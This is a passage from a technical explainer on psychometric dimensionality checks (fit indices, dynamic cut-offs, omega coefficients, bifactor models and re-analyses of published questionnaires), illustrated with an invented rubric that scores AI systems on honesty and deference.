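- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, divides the model's misfit by its degrees of freedom before taking the square root. The degrees of freedom are the number of variances and covariances minus the number of values the model estimates, here 78 − 24 = 54.
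- CFI, the comparative fit index, measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items correlate. It is 1 for a perfect fit.

RMSEA and CFI usually come from maximum likelihood, a different way of fitting the model. For version B, maximum likelihood gives a misfit of 2.72 for the one-factor model and 6.48 for the model with no correlations. RMSEA is therefore √(2.72/54) = .22 and CFI is 1 − 2.72/6.48 = .58. The fitted factor mostly reflects one of the two traits, with loadings of about .75 on one set of items and .40 on the other. Because the sets are symmetrical, either could have the higher loadings, so a developer might name the factor "honesty" or "deference" by chance.

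A model with two correlated factors leaves all residuals at zero, so SRMR and RMSEA are 0 and CFI is 1. Sampling would add some noise, but the two-factor model would still fit much better than a one-factor model.

Researchers can also use a chi-square test to check whether the misfit is larger than sampling error would produce. Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) explain in *A tutorial on evaluating confirmatory factor analysis with lavaan and dynamic* that in large samples the test will almost certainly reject any model, even a useful one. Researchers therefore report the fit indices as well.

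Comparisons are rarely as clear as in version B. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), parallel analysis suggested two factors, but some other criteria gave some support for one. RMSEA was .115 for the one-factor model and .077 for the two-factor model. The researchers chose two factors, partly because earlier theory distinguished cognitive from affective trust.

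### Why fixed cut-offs are disputed

Most researchers judge fit by thresholds that Hu and Bentler proposed in 1999: a CFI of at least .95, an RMSEA of at most .06 and an SRMR of at most .08. They derived these thresholds from simulated models with three factors and five items per factor. They wanted to detect two faults, missing cross-loadings (an item that also loads on another factor) and missing correlations between factors. A one-factor model cannot have either fault, since it has no second factor.

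The thresholds can also give misleading results about dimensionality. Here is how a one-factor model fits two more invented twelve-item scales, both with six items on each of two traits:

| Index | Usual cut-off | Strong items (.775), traits correlate at .83 | Weak items (.40), traits correlate at .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | at least .95 | .93 | .69 |
| RMSEA | at most .06 | .095 | .058 |
| SRMR | at most .08 | .046 | .051 |

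A one-factor model fits the scale with two barely related traits acceptably by RMSEA, but not the scale with two nearly identical traits. It fits both acceptably by SRMR. Items that only weakly reflect their trait have small correlations with each other, so even a badly wrong model leaves only small residuals.

Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, studied the problem with about six million simulated datasets. In a part of the study that closely resembles the comparison above, they fitted a one-factor model to data from either one factor or two factors that correlated at .7, .5 or .3. They also varied the number of items, the response options, the loadings, the sample size and the fitting method. On average, all the indices showed worse fit as the correlation between the two factors fell. But when the model was wrong,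 the indices were often more closely related to other features of the data, especially the size of the loadings, than to how wrong the model was.

Groskurth and colleagues also worked out the CFI cut-offs that would reject a correct model only 5% of the time. For a one-factor model with six items and a sample of 200, the cut-off was .813 when the loadings were .40 and .979 when they were .80, with everything else the same. The usual cut-off of .95 is therefore too strict when the loadings are .40 and too lenient when they are .80.

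They suggest tailoring the cut-off to the scale. One way is McNeish and Wolf's dynamic fit index approach, which Boivin and colleagues explain step by step. The researcher fits a model, and software then simulates 500 datasets from a version of that model with a deliberate fault. The software fits the original model to each dataset and looks for a cut-off on each index that would flag at least 95% of them as misfitting. It then repeats the simulation without the fault to check that the cut-off would accept correct models.

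For a one-factor model, the deliberate fault is extra correlation between items. In *Mental Health and Well-being Measures for Mean Comparison and Screening in Adolescents*, Black, Humphrey and colleagues (2023) used versions with residual correlations of .30 among a third, two thirds or all of the items. They accepted a scale as unidimensional straight away only if all three indices matched the level for a model without faults. The others went on to exploratory graph analysis and, if that suggested several dimensions, to a bifactor model. With data from 37,149 adolescents, five of the eight scales passed this staged test.

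Tailored, or dynamic, cut-offs can make a model's fit look better or worse than fixed cut-offs do. Boivin and colleagues analysed 527 students' answers to a 13-item questionnaire about academic goals. The questionnaire's three-factor model mostly passed the fixed cut-offs but failed the dynamic ones. *Time for a Measurement Check-Up* tested two relationship questionnaires and found mixed fit by the traditional standards but good fit by the dynamic ones.

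Dynamic cut-offs are an improvement, but someone still has to decide how large a fault must be to matter. For a value-conformity scale, the relevant fault is a second trait that a developer would want to know about, and a residual correlation of .30 among a third of the items may or may not correspond to one. Comparing the one-factor model with a two-factor model avoids some of this difficulty, provided someone has identified the right two factors.

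### Five-point and pass/fail items

The calculations so far treat item scores as continuous, but real rubric lines often allow only five scores, or two, which weakens the correlations between items. If every item in version B became a pass/fail line that half the systems passed, and the underlying scores were normally distributed, the correlation of .60 would fall to .41 and the correlation of .20 to .13.

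Unequal pass rates cause a more serious problem. An item that 90% of systems pass and an item that 50% pass cannot correlate above .33, even if both measure the same trait perfectly. A rubric with six easy items and six hard ones could therefore seem to have two factors when it measures one trait.

Polychoric correlations are meant to fix this. The researcher assumes that each item's score depends on which thresholds a hidden, normally distributed variable has crossed, and estimates the correlations between these hidden variables. For pass/fail items, they are called tetrachoric correlations. In confirmatory analysis, researchers can fit a model to these correlations with estimators such as DWLS (diagonally weighted least squares) or the related WLSMV.

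It is less clear whether polychoric correlations help in choosing the number of factors. Markos and Tsigilis note that researchers often prefer them for ordinal data, but Cosemans and colleagues found ordinary correlations more accurate for yes/no items. With strong items and a 50–50 split, parallel analysis was right 96 to 99% of the time with ordinary correlations and 71 to 91% with tetrachoric ones, the polychoric correlations for yes/no items. However, all the items in each dataset had the same split, so the problem of mixing easy and hard items could not arise. For a rubric whose items have very different pass rates, it would be unwise to rely on ordinary correlations alone.

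Ordinal estimators also make fixed cut-offs riskier. When Groskurth and colleagues fitted a one-factor model to two-factor data, every index except SRMR was least sensitive to the error under DWLS. A developer who chooses an estimator suited to five-point data and applies the usual thresholds could therefore be more likely to miss a second trait. Black and colleagues treated items with at least five options as continuous, which let them use dynamic cut-offs. They checked the one scale with three options using DWLS and fixed cut-offs. *Dynamic Fit Index (DFI) Cutoffs for CFA Models with Categorical Variables* has since provided software guidance for yes/no and Likert items.

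### A ratio for telling two sets apart

Researchers who already suspect two traits can use a simpler check, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT. It is a test of discriminant validity, which means evidence that measures of supposedly different traits can be told apart. The calculation takes the mean correlation between items from different sets and divides it by the typical correlation within the sets:

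HTMT = mean correlation between sets / √(mean correlation within set 1 × mean correlation within set 2)

By convention, a ratio below .85 counts as evidence that the two sets measure different traits. Version B has a ratio of .20/.60 = .33, the same as the correlation between its factors. The ratio is 0 for version A and 1 for the one-trait scale.

The .85 cut-off is a convention, like the others. In the example where honesty and deference items correlated at .50, the ratio is .83, so the traits would count as distinct under HTMT, while parallel analysis would keep a single factor. A developer would have to decide whether such closely related traits deserve separate scores. HTMT also works only for sets of items that the researcher has specified in advance. If the real division is between items about medical advice and items about everything else, comparing honesty with deference won't reveal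 it.

### What a factor means

Factor analysis groups items, and people then decide what to call each group. The factor behind the six honesty items could be polite hedging, or the general skill of newer systems at this kind of task. To find out, a developer needs evidence from outside the scale, such as whether the score predicts how often a system makes false statements.

The wording of items can also produce factors. Suppose all six honesty items describe good conduct and all six deference items describe bad conduct, so the researcher reverses the deference scores before adding them up. Raters who tend to agree with any statement would then raise the honesty scores and lower the deference scores. Two factors could appear even if honesty and deference were the same trait, and the researcher could not tell from the eigenvalues or fit indices whether wording or content was the cause. A better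 design would include both kinds of wording in each set, so that a wording factor would include items from both sets.

The choice of items also limits what factor analysis can find. The Office of Scale Research's *Ignoring Dimensionality* gives the example of five items about attitude to a brand and one about intention to buy. The intention item may load with the others because there are no similar items for it to form a factor with, while five items of each kind would very likely produce two factors. A rubric with eleven honesty items and one deference item could look unidimensional for the same reason.

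### Too few systems

Simulation studies of these methods usually use at least 100 rows of data, and often several hundred. A developer who compares AI systems may have only ten or twenty. Even with 50 systems, the estimate of a true correlation of .20 can easily fall between about −.08 and .45, so version B could look like version A or like a scale that measures two closely related traits.

Five systems, as in the small table at the start, are too few to test the number of dimensions. Five rows can produce at most four eigenvalues above zero, however many items there are. For twelve items, those four must add up to 12, so they average 3, and the Kaiser rule would probably indicate several factors even in pure noise. Running each system a thousand times would give 5,000 rows and much more precise averages, but the evidence about how systems differ would still come from only five of them.

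## Omega coefficients and the share due to one general factor

Factor analysis finds two factors in version B, but a developer can't tell from the number of factors how much of the total score comes from what the two traits share. If the shared part accounted for nearly all of it, a single score might still be good enough. Omega coefficients estimate shares of this kind. Several coefficients are called omega, and the easiest one to obtain assumes that the items have only one factor.

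### Omega from a one-factor model

Researchers usually credit omega to the psychometrician Roderick McDonald, whose textbook *Test Theory* (1999) gives the formula. The researcher fits a model with a single factor and adds up the loadings. If every item has a variance of 1, an item's error variance is 1 minus its squared loading, and

omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

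Omega's numerator is the variance that the factor contributes to the total score, and its denominator is the total score's variance according to the model. The formula sums the loadings before squaring them because the factor moves all the items together, while the errors are unrelated and partly cancel out.

Alpha matches the share of score variance due to one general factor only when all the loadings are equal, but omega allows them to differ. For a one-factor scale with six items that load .9 and six that load .3, omega is .89 and alpha is .87. Stanford AIMS Lab prefers omega for AI benchmarks because a few items separate the strongest models and most others no longer do.

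*Thinking thrice about sum scores* (2022) lists four conditions for alpha to equal omega: equal loadings, a single factor, uncorrelated errors, and a linear relation between the items and the factor. Someone who replaces alpha with this omega no longer has to assume equal loadings but still has to assume the other three conditions.

Omega can exceed the customary .70 even when the assumption of a single factor is false. In version A of the invented scale, maximum likelihood gives six items loadings of .775 and the other six loadings of zero. Omega is then 21.6/30 = .72, although half the items are unrelated to the factor. In version B, omega is .86 with maximum-likelihood loadings and .88, the same as alpha, with least-squares loadings.

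Some software divides by the variance of the actual total score instead of the variance the model predicts. That would lower the maximum-likelihood omegas to .45 and .76. A large gap between the two calculations is a sign that the model is wrong, but the gap is often small. Bell, Chalmers and Flora (2023) found in *The Impact of Measurement Model Misspecification on Coefficient Omega Estimates* that the choice changed the average error by no more than .03. Unlike version A, their simulated scales all had a real factor common to every item.

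Bell and colleagues simulated scales of 8 and 16 items, with samples of 100 to 1,000, to measure how far the one-factor omega overstates the share of variance due to a common factor when the items also form two groups. When the true share was .85, omega was too high by .08 to .10. When the true share was .60, it was too high by about .15 for the short scale and by .25 to .28 for the long one. A researcher with a 16-item scale could report an omega of about .87 when the common factor accounts for only 60% of the variance.

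With very few items, this omega can rise as the correlations become less uniform. Schweizer, Wang and Ren (2025), in *Overestimation of Internal Consistency by Coefficient Omega*, compared sets of four items with a mean correlation of .40. Omega was .73 when all the correlations were equal. When some were .60 and others .20, omega was .76 in one arrangement and .73 in another. In the first arrangement, the factor was nearly identical to a single item, which loaded .98 on it. Alpha would be .73 in all three cases.

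Even a small departure from one factor can lower omega. In *Your Coefficient Alpha Is Probably Wrong, but Which Coefficient Omega Is Right?*, Flora (2020) analysed five questions about openness that 2,726 people had answered. Alpha was .60 and omega was .61. Two of the questions were reverse-keyed (agreement indicated less openness), and their scores were slightly more correlated than the factor could explain. Once the model allowed for this, omega fell to .56.

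Psychologists disagree about whether omega should replace alpha. McNeish (2018) argued that it should in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here*. Raykov and Marcoulides replied in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We Still Need You!* that alpha estimates reliability dependably when its conditions hold. Doval, Viladrich and Angulo-Brunet, in *Coefficient Alpha*, describe alpha as regaining acceptance. Whichever coefficient estimates reliability better, switching from alpha to a one-factor omega won't show a developer that a scale measures two traits.

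### The bifactor model

To separate what all the items share from what only some of them share, researchers use a bifactor model. It contains a general factor, which affects every item, and group factors, which each affect only some of the items:

item score = general loading × general factor + group loading × group factor + error

The model does not allow these factors to correlate. In version B, the general factor would be whatever makes some systems score higher on both honesty and deference. The two group factors would be the part of honesty and the part of deference that are unrelated to the general factor.

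Researchers can fit this model directly, as a confirmatory analysis, or reach it through the Schmid-Leiman transformation. R Documentation's *Calculate McDonald's omega estimates of general and total factor saturation*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, describes the second route. For version B it works like this:

1. Find the rotated factors. Each item loads .775 on its own trait, and the traits correlate at .33.
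2. Treat the traits as if they were items and find the factor that explains their correlation. If both load equally on it, each loads √.33 = .577.
3. Multiply to get each item's general loading, .775 × .577 = .447.
4. Give the rest of the trait to the group factor, so that each item has a group loading of .775 × √(1 − .33) = .632.

The squares of .447 and .632 are .20 and .40. They add up to .60, the same share of each item's variance that the two correlated factors explained.

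### Three shares

Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005), in *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, set out how the omegas from this model relate to alpha. Omega total is the share of the total score's variance due to all the common factors together. Omega hierarchical is the share due to the general factor alone:

omega hierarchical = (sum of general loadings)² / variance of the total

The total score on version B has a variance of 62.4. The general factor contributes (12 × .447)² = 28.8. Each group factor contributes (6 × .632)² = 14.4, so the two together also contribute 28.8, and the remaining 4.8 is error. Omega total is 57.6/62.4 = .92 and omega hierarchical is 28.8/62.4 = .46.

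Explained common variance (ECV) describes the items, not their total score. It is the sum of the squared general loadings divided by the sum of all squared loadings, general and group. For version B, that is 2.4/7.2 = .33.

| Twelve-item scale | Alpha | One-factor omega | Omega total | Omega hierarchical | ECV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: two unrelated traits | .82 | .72 | .90 | 0 | 0 |
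| Version B: two related traits | .88 | .86 | .92 | .46 | .33 |
| One trait | .82 | .82 | .82 | .82 | 1 |

The scales are in the right order only in the last two columns. Omega total is a good estimate of reliability, except that it counts any stable variance specific to a single item as error. But version A is more reliable than the one-trait scale, so omega total does not help in judging dimensionality. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* (2026) found that omega total stayed very high across different hierarchical structures and numbers of factors.

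The square root of omega hierarchical is the correlation between the total score and the general factor. For version B this correlation is .68, so a developer who picks the system with the highest total will often not pick the one highest on what honesty and deference have in common.

Adding more items of the same kind would hardly raise omega hierarchical. With 30 honesty items and 30 deference items, version B would have an alpha of .98 but an omega hierarchical of only .49. R Documentation gives a formula for a test of infinite length, and for version B the limit is .50. More items average out the error but not the group factors.

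Alpha can't be used as a rough estimate of omega hierarchical either. Zinbarg and colleagues constructed one six-item scale with an alpha of .76 and an omega hierarchical of .45, and another with an alpha of .71 and an omega hierarchical of .73. Strong group factors raise alpha above omega hierarchical, while very unequal loadings lower it below. The two are guaranteed to be equal only when all items load equally on a single factor, and the researcher doesn't yet know whether the scale has a single factor.

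They also discuss beta, an older coefficient of Revelle's that doesn't require a factor model. Alpha averages over all the ways to split the scale in half, while beta uses only the split with the lowest reliability, which for the invented scale is honesty against deference. Beta is 0 for version A and .46 for version B. It equals omega hierarchical here because the general loadings are equal, but the two coefficients can differ widely when the loadings are unequal.

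The same calculation works for subscores. In version B, 60% of the variance in the sum of the six honesty items comes from the honesty group factor, 30% from the general factor and 10% from error. The honesty group factor accounts for only 23% of the variance in the twelve-item total, so the honesty subscore is the better choice for a developer who wants to measure honesty specifically.

### Why two traits are too few

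The .46 for version B depends on the assumption, made in step 2 above, that both traits have the same loading on the general factor. The correlations determine only the product of the two loadings, which must be .33. The model would fit equally well if the general factor were identical to honesty, with a loading of 1, and deference loaded .33 on it. Omega hierarchical would then be .62 and the ECV would be .56. The fit would also be the same if the general factor were identical to deference and honesty loaded .33 on it.

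With three or more group factors, this problem usually disappears because there are enough correlations to determine each loading. With two, the software has to impose a constraint. The R function sets the loadings equal unless the user chooses to equate the general factor with the first or second group factor, and it prints a message that the model is not well defined. For version B, equal loadings give the lowest possible omega hierarchical, .46, and a developer could raise it to .62 by changing this one setting.

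Zinbarg, Revelle and Yovel (2007), in *Estimating ωh for structures containing two group factors*, found that a wrong constraint causes considerable bias only when items are much less closely related across groups than within them. On the invented scale, for example, omega hierarchical would be .86 under any of these constraints if honesty and deference items correlated at .50 instead of .20. So the coefficient is least certain when the two traits are clearly different, which is when a developer most needs it. A value-conformity scale with a third group of items, such as items on avoiding harm, would be easier to analyse.

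### Which omega a paper reports

Part of the confusion over names goes back to McDonald, who used the same letter for the share due to all the common factors and the share due to the general factor. Zinbarg and colleagues introduced "omega hierarchical" in 2005 to distinguish the two, but the ambiguity persists in later papers. *Best Alternatives to Cronbach's Alpha Reliability in Realistic Conditions* (2016) gives the one-factor formula the symbol for omega total. Edwards, Joyner and Schatschneider (2021), in *A Simulation Study on the Performance of Different Reliability Estimation Methods*, tested "omega" and "Revelle's omega" as separate coefficients.

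The software differs too:

- OMEGA, a tool for the statistics packages SPSS and SAS, calculates omega with one line of code. Hayes and Coutts (2020), in *OMEGA*, offer it as a way to abandon alpha. Bell and colleagues point out that such tools return the one-factor omega whether or not one factor fits.
- The reliability function in the R package semTools uses whatever model the researcher has already fitted, and prints three rows labelled omega, omega2 and omega3. As Flora notes, its help page calls the third "hierarchical omega", even if the model has a single factor and no group factors.
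- The omega function in the R package psych returns alpha, omega hierarchical, its limit for an infinitely long test, and omega total. It looks for three group factors by default, which is one too many for the invented scale.

A paper on version B could therefore truthfully report an omega of .92, .86 or .46. The .92 is the share of score variance due to everything the items have in common, including both traits, but a reader who sees only "omega = .92" could easily take it as better evidence for a single trait than an alpha of .88. Authors should name the coefficient and the model, and print the loadings.

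Another default in the psych function could mislead a developer. The function reverses any item that loads negatively on the general factor, and according to R Documentation, this can overestimate the factor. Suppose that systems that follow the operator's rules tend to be less candid, so that honesty and deference items correlate at −.20. The plain sum of the twelve items would still have an alpha of .70. The function would reverse one set of items, obtain the same correlations as version B and report an omega hierarchical of .46. That value would describe honesty minus deference, which nobody intends to use as a score. The output marks reversed items with a minus sign, so a developer who checks it can easily catch the mistake.

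### Do bifactor models fit too easily?

Critics of bifactor models say that these models fit almost any data. Bell and colleagues cite simulations in which a bifactor model fitted at least as well as the correct model when the data came from one factor, two factors or a hierarchy. Bonifay and Cai (2017) found that the bifactor model fitted a high percentage of datasets that followed random patterns. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a general factor exists.

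One reply is that researchers shouldn't rely on fit. Rodriguez, Reise and Haviland (2016), in *Evaluating bifactor models*, complain that authors typically conclude that a bifactor model fits best without exploring the omegas and related indices. A bifactor model with general loadings of zero fits version A perfectly, but its omega hierarchical is 0, so the developer shouldn't use the total as a measure of one trait.

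Bell and colleagues also found that omega hierarchical is fairly robust to using the wrong model. It was nearly unbiased when the true structure was a single factor with correlated errors. It also did well when a broad factor acted on the items only through narrower ones, apart from a small bias in the hardest condition. This answers part of the criticism well, but in every structure they tested, some factor influenced all the items, so the results don't show what happens when there is no such factor. Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues (2006), in *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable*, compared seven ways of estimating omega hierarchical and found that two were very unstable when there was no general factor. They advise looking at the loadings on the general factor first. If only a few items have sizeable loadings, the factor is not general.

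Small samples also make bifactor models hard to estimate. When Bell and colleagues fitted the correct bifactor model to samples of 100, between 27% and 69% of attempts failed to produce a usable solution, depending on the scale. A developer with a sample of twenty AI systems has little chance of estimating such a model well.

No amount of data would show whether version B measures one general trait or two correlated traits, because both models fit equally well. One underlying disposition may make systems both more honest and more deferential, or honesty and deference may be separate traits that correlate because developers who train hard for one also tend to train hard for the other. Omega hierarchical is .46 in both cases.

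### How high is high enough?

There is no agreed threshold for omega hierarchical. *Development of a healthy ageing index in Latin American countries* treats a value above .80 as a sign that the general factor dominates. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the German WISC-V for Clinical Interpretability*, on an intelligence test, cites a recommendation that values be at least .50 and preferably near .75. Version B fails both standards with equal loadings, but it meets the .50 minimum if the developer equates the general factor with honesty.

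An omega hierarchical above .80 doesn't mean that a scale measures one trait, either. A longer rubric with ten traits, six items on each, and the same correlations as version B (.60 within a trait and .20 between traits) has an omega hierarchical of .81, because the ten group factors largely average out in the total while the general factor adds up across all 60 items. Its ECV is still .33. The total is a decent measure of what the ten traits share, but two systems with the same total could differ a lot on any one of them.

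R Documentation describes explained common variance (ECV) as a better indicator of unidimensionality than of how much the general factor contributes to the total score. *unidim* proposes a new index that combines the strength of the general factor with how similar the items are to one another. On 45 public personality and ability measures, the index was more sensitive to unidimensionality than alpha, ECV or either omega, and depended less on the number of items.

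How close the data must be to unidimensional also depends on the purpose. Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013) examined ECV and omega hierarchical as signs that data are "unidimensional enough" for a one-factor model, mainly to avoid excessive bias when researchers relate the factor to other variables. A release decision needs a stricter standard if a serious weakness on one trait can go unnoticed in the average.

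### What the general factor might be

Omega hierarchical measures the strength of whatever affects all the items, which may not be value conformity. It could be a response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of what the item says. It could also be a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria.

Suppose that honesty and deference are unrelated, and one judge scores every response on all twelve items. The judge is more lenient on some responses than on others, and this leniency accounts for 20% of each item's variance. The item's own trait accounts for 40%, and the rest is noise. Two items on the same trait then correlate at .60, and an honesty item correlates at .20 with a deference item, the same correlations as in version B. The general factor here is the judge's leniency, and the omega hierarchical of .46 is the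 share of variance in total scores that comes from it.

A judge whose leniency varied more would make the statistics look better. If leniency accounted for 50% of each item's variance and the trait for only 10%, omega hierarchical would be .86. That would pass every threshold above, even though the total score would mostly reflect the judge's leniency.

Pooling many responses from each of several AI systems can create a similar problem, because differences between systems mix with differences between responses from the same system. Strauss and Preacher discuss how such grouped data can look like a bifactor structure if researchers analyse it all at one level. The general factor might then reflect little more than which system wrote the response.

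A developer could test whether a general factor comes from the judge by having a second judge score the same responses independently. If the factor is mostly one judge's leniency, the two judges' general factors should barely correlate. If they correlate strongly, the factor probably reflects something in the responses, though that could just be length if both judges favor long answers.

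## What re-analyses of questionnaires answered by people found

The invented scales show that a scale can have a high alpha while measuring two traits, but not how often this happens in practice. To find that out, researchers have to test the structure of questionnaires that people actually use.

### Fifteen psychological questionnaires

*Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology* (Hussey and Hughes, 2020) re-analysed data from Project Implicit, a research website where 81,986 people answered one or more of fifteen questionnaires between 2004 and 2007. The questionnaires included the Big Five Inventory (a personality test) and the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale. Some contain several separately scored scales, making 26 scales in all.

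Hussey and Hughes gave each scale four tests:

- **Internal consistency:** omega total had to be at least .70. They preferred omega total to alpha but kept alpha's customary threshold.
- **Stability:** when people answered again, their two scores had to correlate at .70 or more.
- **Structure:** a one-factor model had to fit at least moderately well by the usual cut-offs.
- **Measurement invariance:** the items had to relate to the factor in the same way in different groups, here men and women, and people above and below the median age of 27.

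| Test | Scales that passed |
|---|---|
| Internal consistency | 88% |
| Stability | 100% |
| Structure | 73% |
| Measurement invariance | 4% |
| All four | 4% |

The only scale to pass all four was the Need for Cognition Scale, which measures how much people enjoy thinking.

Most of the drop from 88% to 4% reported in the abstract comes from the test of measurement invariance. A scale can measure a single trait and still fail that test, for example if men and women with equal self-esteem answer one item differently. The 73% that passed the one-factor test is more relevant to whether a scale measures one trait. Of the 26 scales, 23 passed on internal consistency and 19 passed the one-factor test, so between four and seven of the 23 consistent scales (17 to 30%) failed the one-factor test.

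Hussey and Hughes chose these questionnaires because the website had data on them, and different choices would have changed the result, so it isn't an error rate for psychology as a whole. They fitted the models with an estimator for ordinal data, the kind that Groskurth and colleagues found less sensitive to a missing second factor. Every scale did worse when Hussey and Hughes switched to maximum likelihood.

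Hussey and Hughes also found that scales failed most often on the tests that researchers report least. One explanation they offer is that researchers improve what reviewers look at. Someone whose new scale has an alpha of .60 will reword and drop items until it reaches .70, and may never test anything else.

### Did the tests ask too much?

In *hidden invalidity of personality measures*, a post on the blog Replication Index, Schimmack (2019) criticized the study before it was published. The main criticism concerned reverse-keyed items. People who tend to agree with any statement weaken the correlation between these items and the others, so a one-factor model fits badly even if all the items measure extraversion.

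Hussey and Hughes defended their simple models by arguing that most researchers add up the items, which tacitly assumes one factor. Schimmack replied that researchers mix the two kinds of item because they expect this bias and want it to cancel out in the total.

That is a good defence of the total score, but it implies that the items reflect more than one thing. In the same post, Schimmack fitted a model to about 160,000 people's answers to another Big Five questionnaire. Besides the five traits, the model needed a factor for agreeing with everything and another for halo, the tendency to describe oneself favourably. With these included, the fit was good (CFI = .965), and each trait's total loaded between .79 and .89 on its own trait. Among men, the openness total also loaded .44 on the halo factor, so it partly measured how favourably they described themselves.

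Schimmack also showed how much depended on the cut-offs. Agreeableness missed a "good" rating because its RMSEA was .063 and the limit was .06. The five personality scales passed 17 of 20 tests of whether loadings and intercepts were equal across groups, yet all five failed on measurement invariance because they did not meet the first requirement, that the one-factor model fit within each group. For these scales, the invariance result therefore largely repeated the result of the structure test.

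Wetzel and Roberts (2020), in *Commentary on Hussey and Hughes (2020)*, raised a similar objection in the journal that published the study. They argued that the models did not match what many of the scales were built to measure, and that judging invariance as pass or fail was too simple. They wanted researchers to consider how large the differences between groups were.

These objections make the 4% hard to interpret. They are less of a problem for the narrower finding that several scales with good internal consistency did not fit a single factor. For some of those scales, though, the extra factor may reflect a habit in how people answer rather than a second trait.

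### A strong general factor and a weaker one

Omega hierarchical is the general factor's share of the variance in the total score, and explained common variance is its share of the variance the items have in common. Both show how far a scale departs from a single factor. Two validation studies from 2026 report bifactor results for scales whose alphas would usually count as excellent.

In *A new lens on wellbeing*, Singh, Nagpal and Jaseel (2026) tested the Wellbeing Scale on 1,795 adults in India, 986 in English and 809 in Hindi. Its items cover financial, physical, social, hedonic (pleasure) and eudaimonic (purpose) wellbeing. In *Development and psychometric validation of the affective evaluation towards pubertal changes scale*, Sumaryanti, Abidin and colleagues (2026) asked 514 Indonesian children aged 9 to 12 how much they liked or disliked the changes of puberty. They used half the sample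 to explore the scale's structure and the other half to test it.

| Scale | Items | Alpha | Omega hierarchical | Explained common variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing, English | 29 | .97 | .93 | about .80 |
| Wellbeing, Hindi | 29 | .97 | .96 | about .87 |
| Attitudes to puberty | 16 | .90 | .70 | .60 |

(The two approximate values follow from the loadings that Singh and colleagues published.)

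The wellbeing total correlates at about .96 or more with its general factor, so it measures whatever the 29 items share well. Even so, a one-factor model missed the researchers' cut-offs in both languages, with a CFI of .840 in English and .933 in Hindi. The bifactor model fitted best, but in the Hindi data it gave one item a negative error variance, which is impossible and suggests that the model was too complicated for the data. The five domains also correlated so strongly that they failed a test of discriminant validity. The omega, rather than the alpha, gives decent grounds for using the total as a single wellbeing score.

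It is less clear that the general factor is wellbeing. Total scores correlated at .72 and .75 with life satisfaction in the two samples, but at only −.06 and −.02 with negative feelings, where Singh and colleagues had expected a clear negative correlation. A tendency to choose high answers could produce this pattern, since it would strengthen the correlation with life satisfaction and cancel out part of the negative correlation with negative feelings.

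The puberty scale has more structure below the general factor. For the original 31 items, the Kaiser rule suggested seven factors, while parallel analysis and the scree plot suggested three. Sumaryanti and colleagues dropped fifteen items and kept three factors, for social, physical and psychological changes. These narrower factors account for about 22% of the variance in the total (omega total of .92 − .70 = .22). The total still correlates at .84 with the general factor, but it can hide opposite feelings about physical and social changes.

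Sumaryanti and colleagues call the scale "predominantly unidimensional with relevant multidimensional components", which seems generous for an explained common variance of .60. They also report that the general factor accounts for 68% of the reliable variance, but their own coefficients give 76% (.70/.92).

The first two factors were also harder to tell apart among boys than among girls. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio between them was .91 among boys, above the .85 limit for treating them as distinct, while no pair of factors exceeded .68 among girls. The same items may come closer to measuring one attitude in boys than in girls, though the gap could be partly chance because that half of the sample had only 111 boys and 139 girls.

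Two scales are too few to show which result is more typical. Researchers tend to fit bifactor models when they already suspect several dimensions, and both of these teams designed or chose a scale with several domains in mind.

### When the statistics disagree

The Family Perceptions of Physician-Family Caregiver Communication scale has seven items, on which relatives of people who died in nursing homes rate how well the doctor communicated with them. *Measuring relatives' perceptions of end-of-life communication with physicians in five countries* (Koniewski, Barańska and colleagues, 2022) states that every earlier study that used the scale reported an alpha of around .90 or higher. One of those studies also found that a single factor fitted American data satisfactorily.

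Koniewski and colleagues analysed answers from 737 bereaved relatives in Belgium, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Alpha was .95, omega hierarchical was .89 and explained common variance was .85. By these figures, the scale is closer to unidimensional than the puberty scale is, and about as close as the wellbeing scale. The one-factor model's CFI was .987, above the usual minimum of .95, but its RMSEA was .274, more than four times the usual limit of .06.

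CFI can be high here because it compares the model with one in which the items are uncorrelated, and these items correlate so strongly that almost any model with a common factor would fit much better than that. RMSEA does not use this comparison, so it is more sensitive to the correlations that the single factor gets wrong.

Some of the misfit comes from two items that overlap. One asks whether the doctor told the family what to expect while their relative was dying, and the other asks whether the doctor helped them understand it. Relatives who never got the information could hardly have had help understanding it. Such overlap makes a one-factor model fail without adding a second trait worth measuring. But RMSEA was still .128 after the researchers removed both items, so the overlap doesn't explain all of the misfit. Extra factors and a bifactor model did not improve the fit much either.

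Koniewski and colleagues conclude from omega hierarchical, explained common variance and beta that the scale is unidimensional. They admit that the overlapping items and the lopsided distribution of answers may have inflated these coefficients. A researcher who relied on RMSEA would have concluded from the same data that the scale is not unidimensional.

They also suggest a four-item version, which is about as reliable as the full scale. It leaves out the two items on what to expect and a third on the patient's wishes for treatment at the end of life. The researchers acknowledge that these are important parts of end-of-life communication. The shorter scale may be more coherent, but it no longer covers whether the doctor discussed the patient's wishes.

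### Combining tests of different things

In *Coefficient Alpha: Interpret With Caution*, Panayides (2013) calculated alpha for mixtures of items that everyone agrees measure different things, so disputes about cut-offs matter less. He used answers from 272 high-school students to a 20-item maths test, a 20-item language test and a six-item questionnaire about their confidence in maths. He pooled items drawn at random from two or three of these and calculated alpha as the pool grew.

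| Items pooled from | Correlation between the factors | Alpha, 6 items | Alpha, 12 items | Alpha, largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and language | .65 | .49 | .76 | .91 (40 items) |
| Maths and maths confidence | .84 | .77 | .88 | .89 (16 items) |
| Language and maths confidence | .53 | .59 | .79 | .80 (16 items) |
| All three | | .60 | .80 | .93 (46 items) |

Every combination had an alpha above .70 by the time it had twelve items. The full maths test had an alpha of .910, and adding all twenty language items lowered it only to .909. A reader could not tell from the two alphas which test included reading comprehension.

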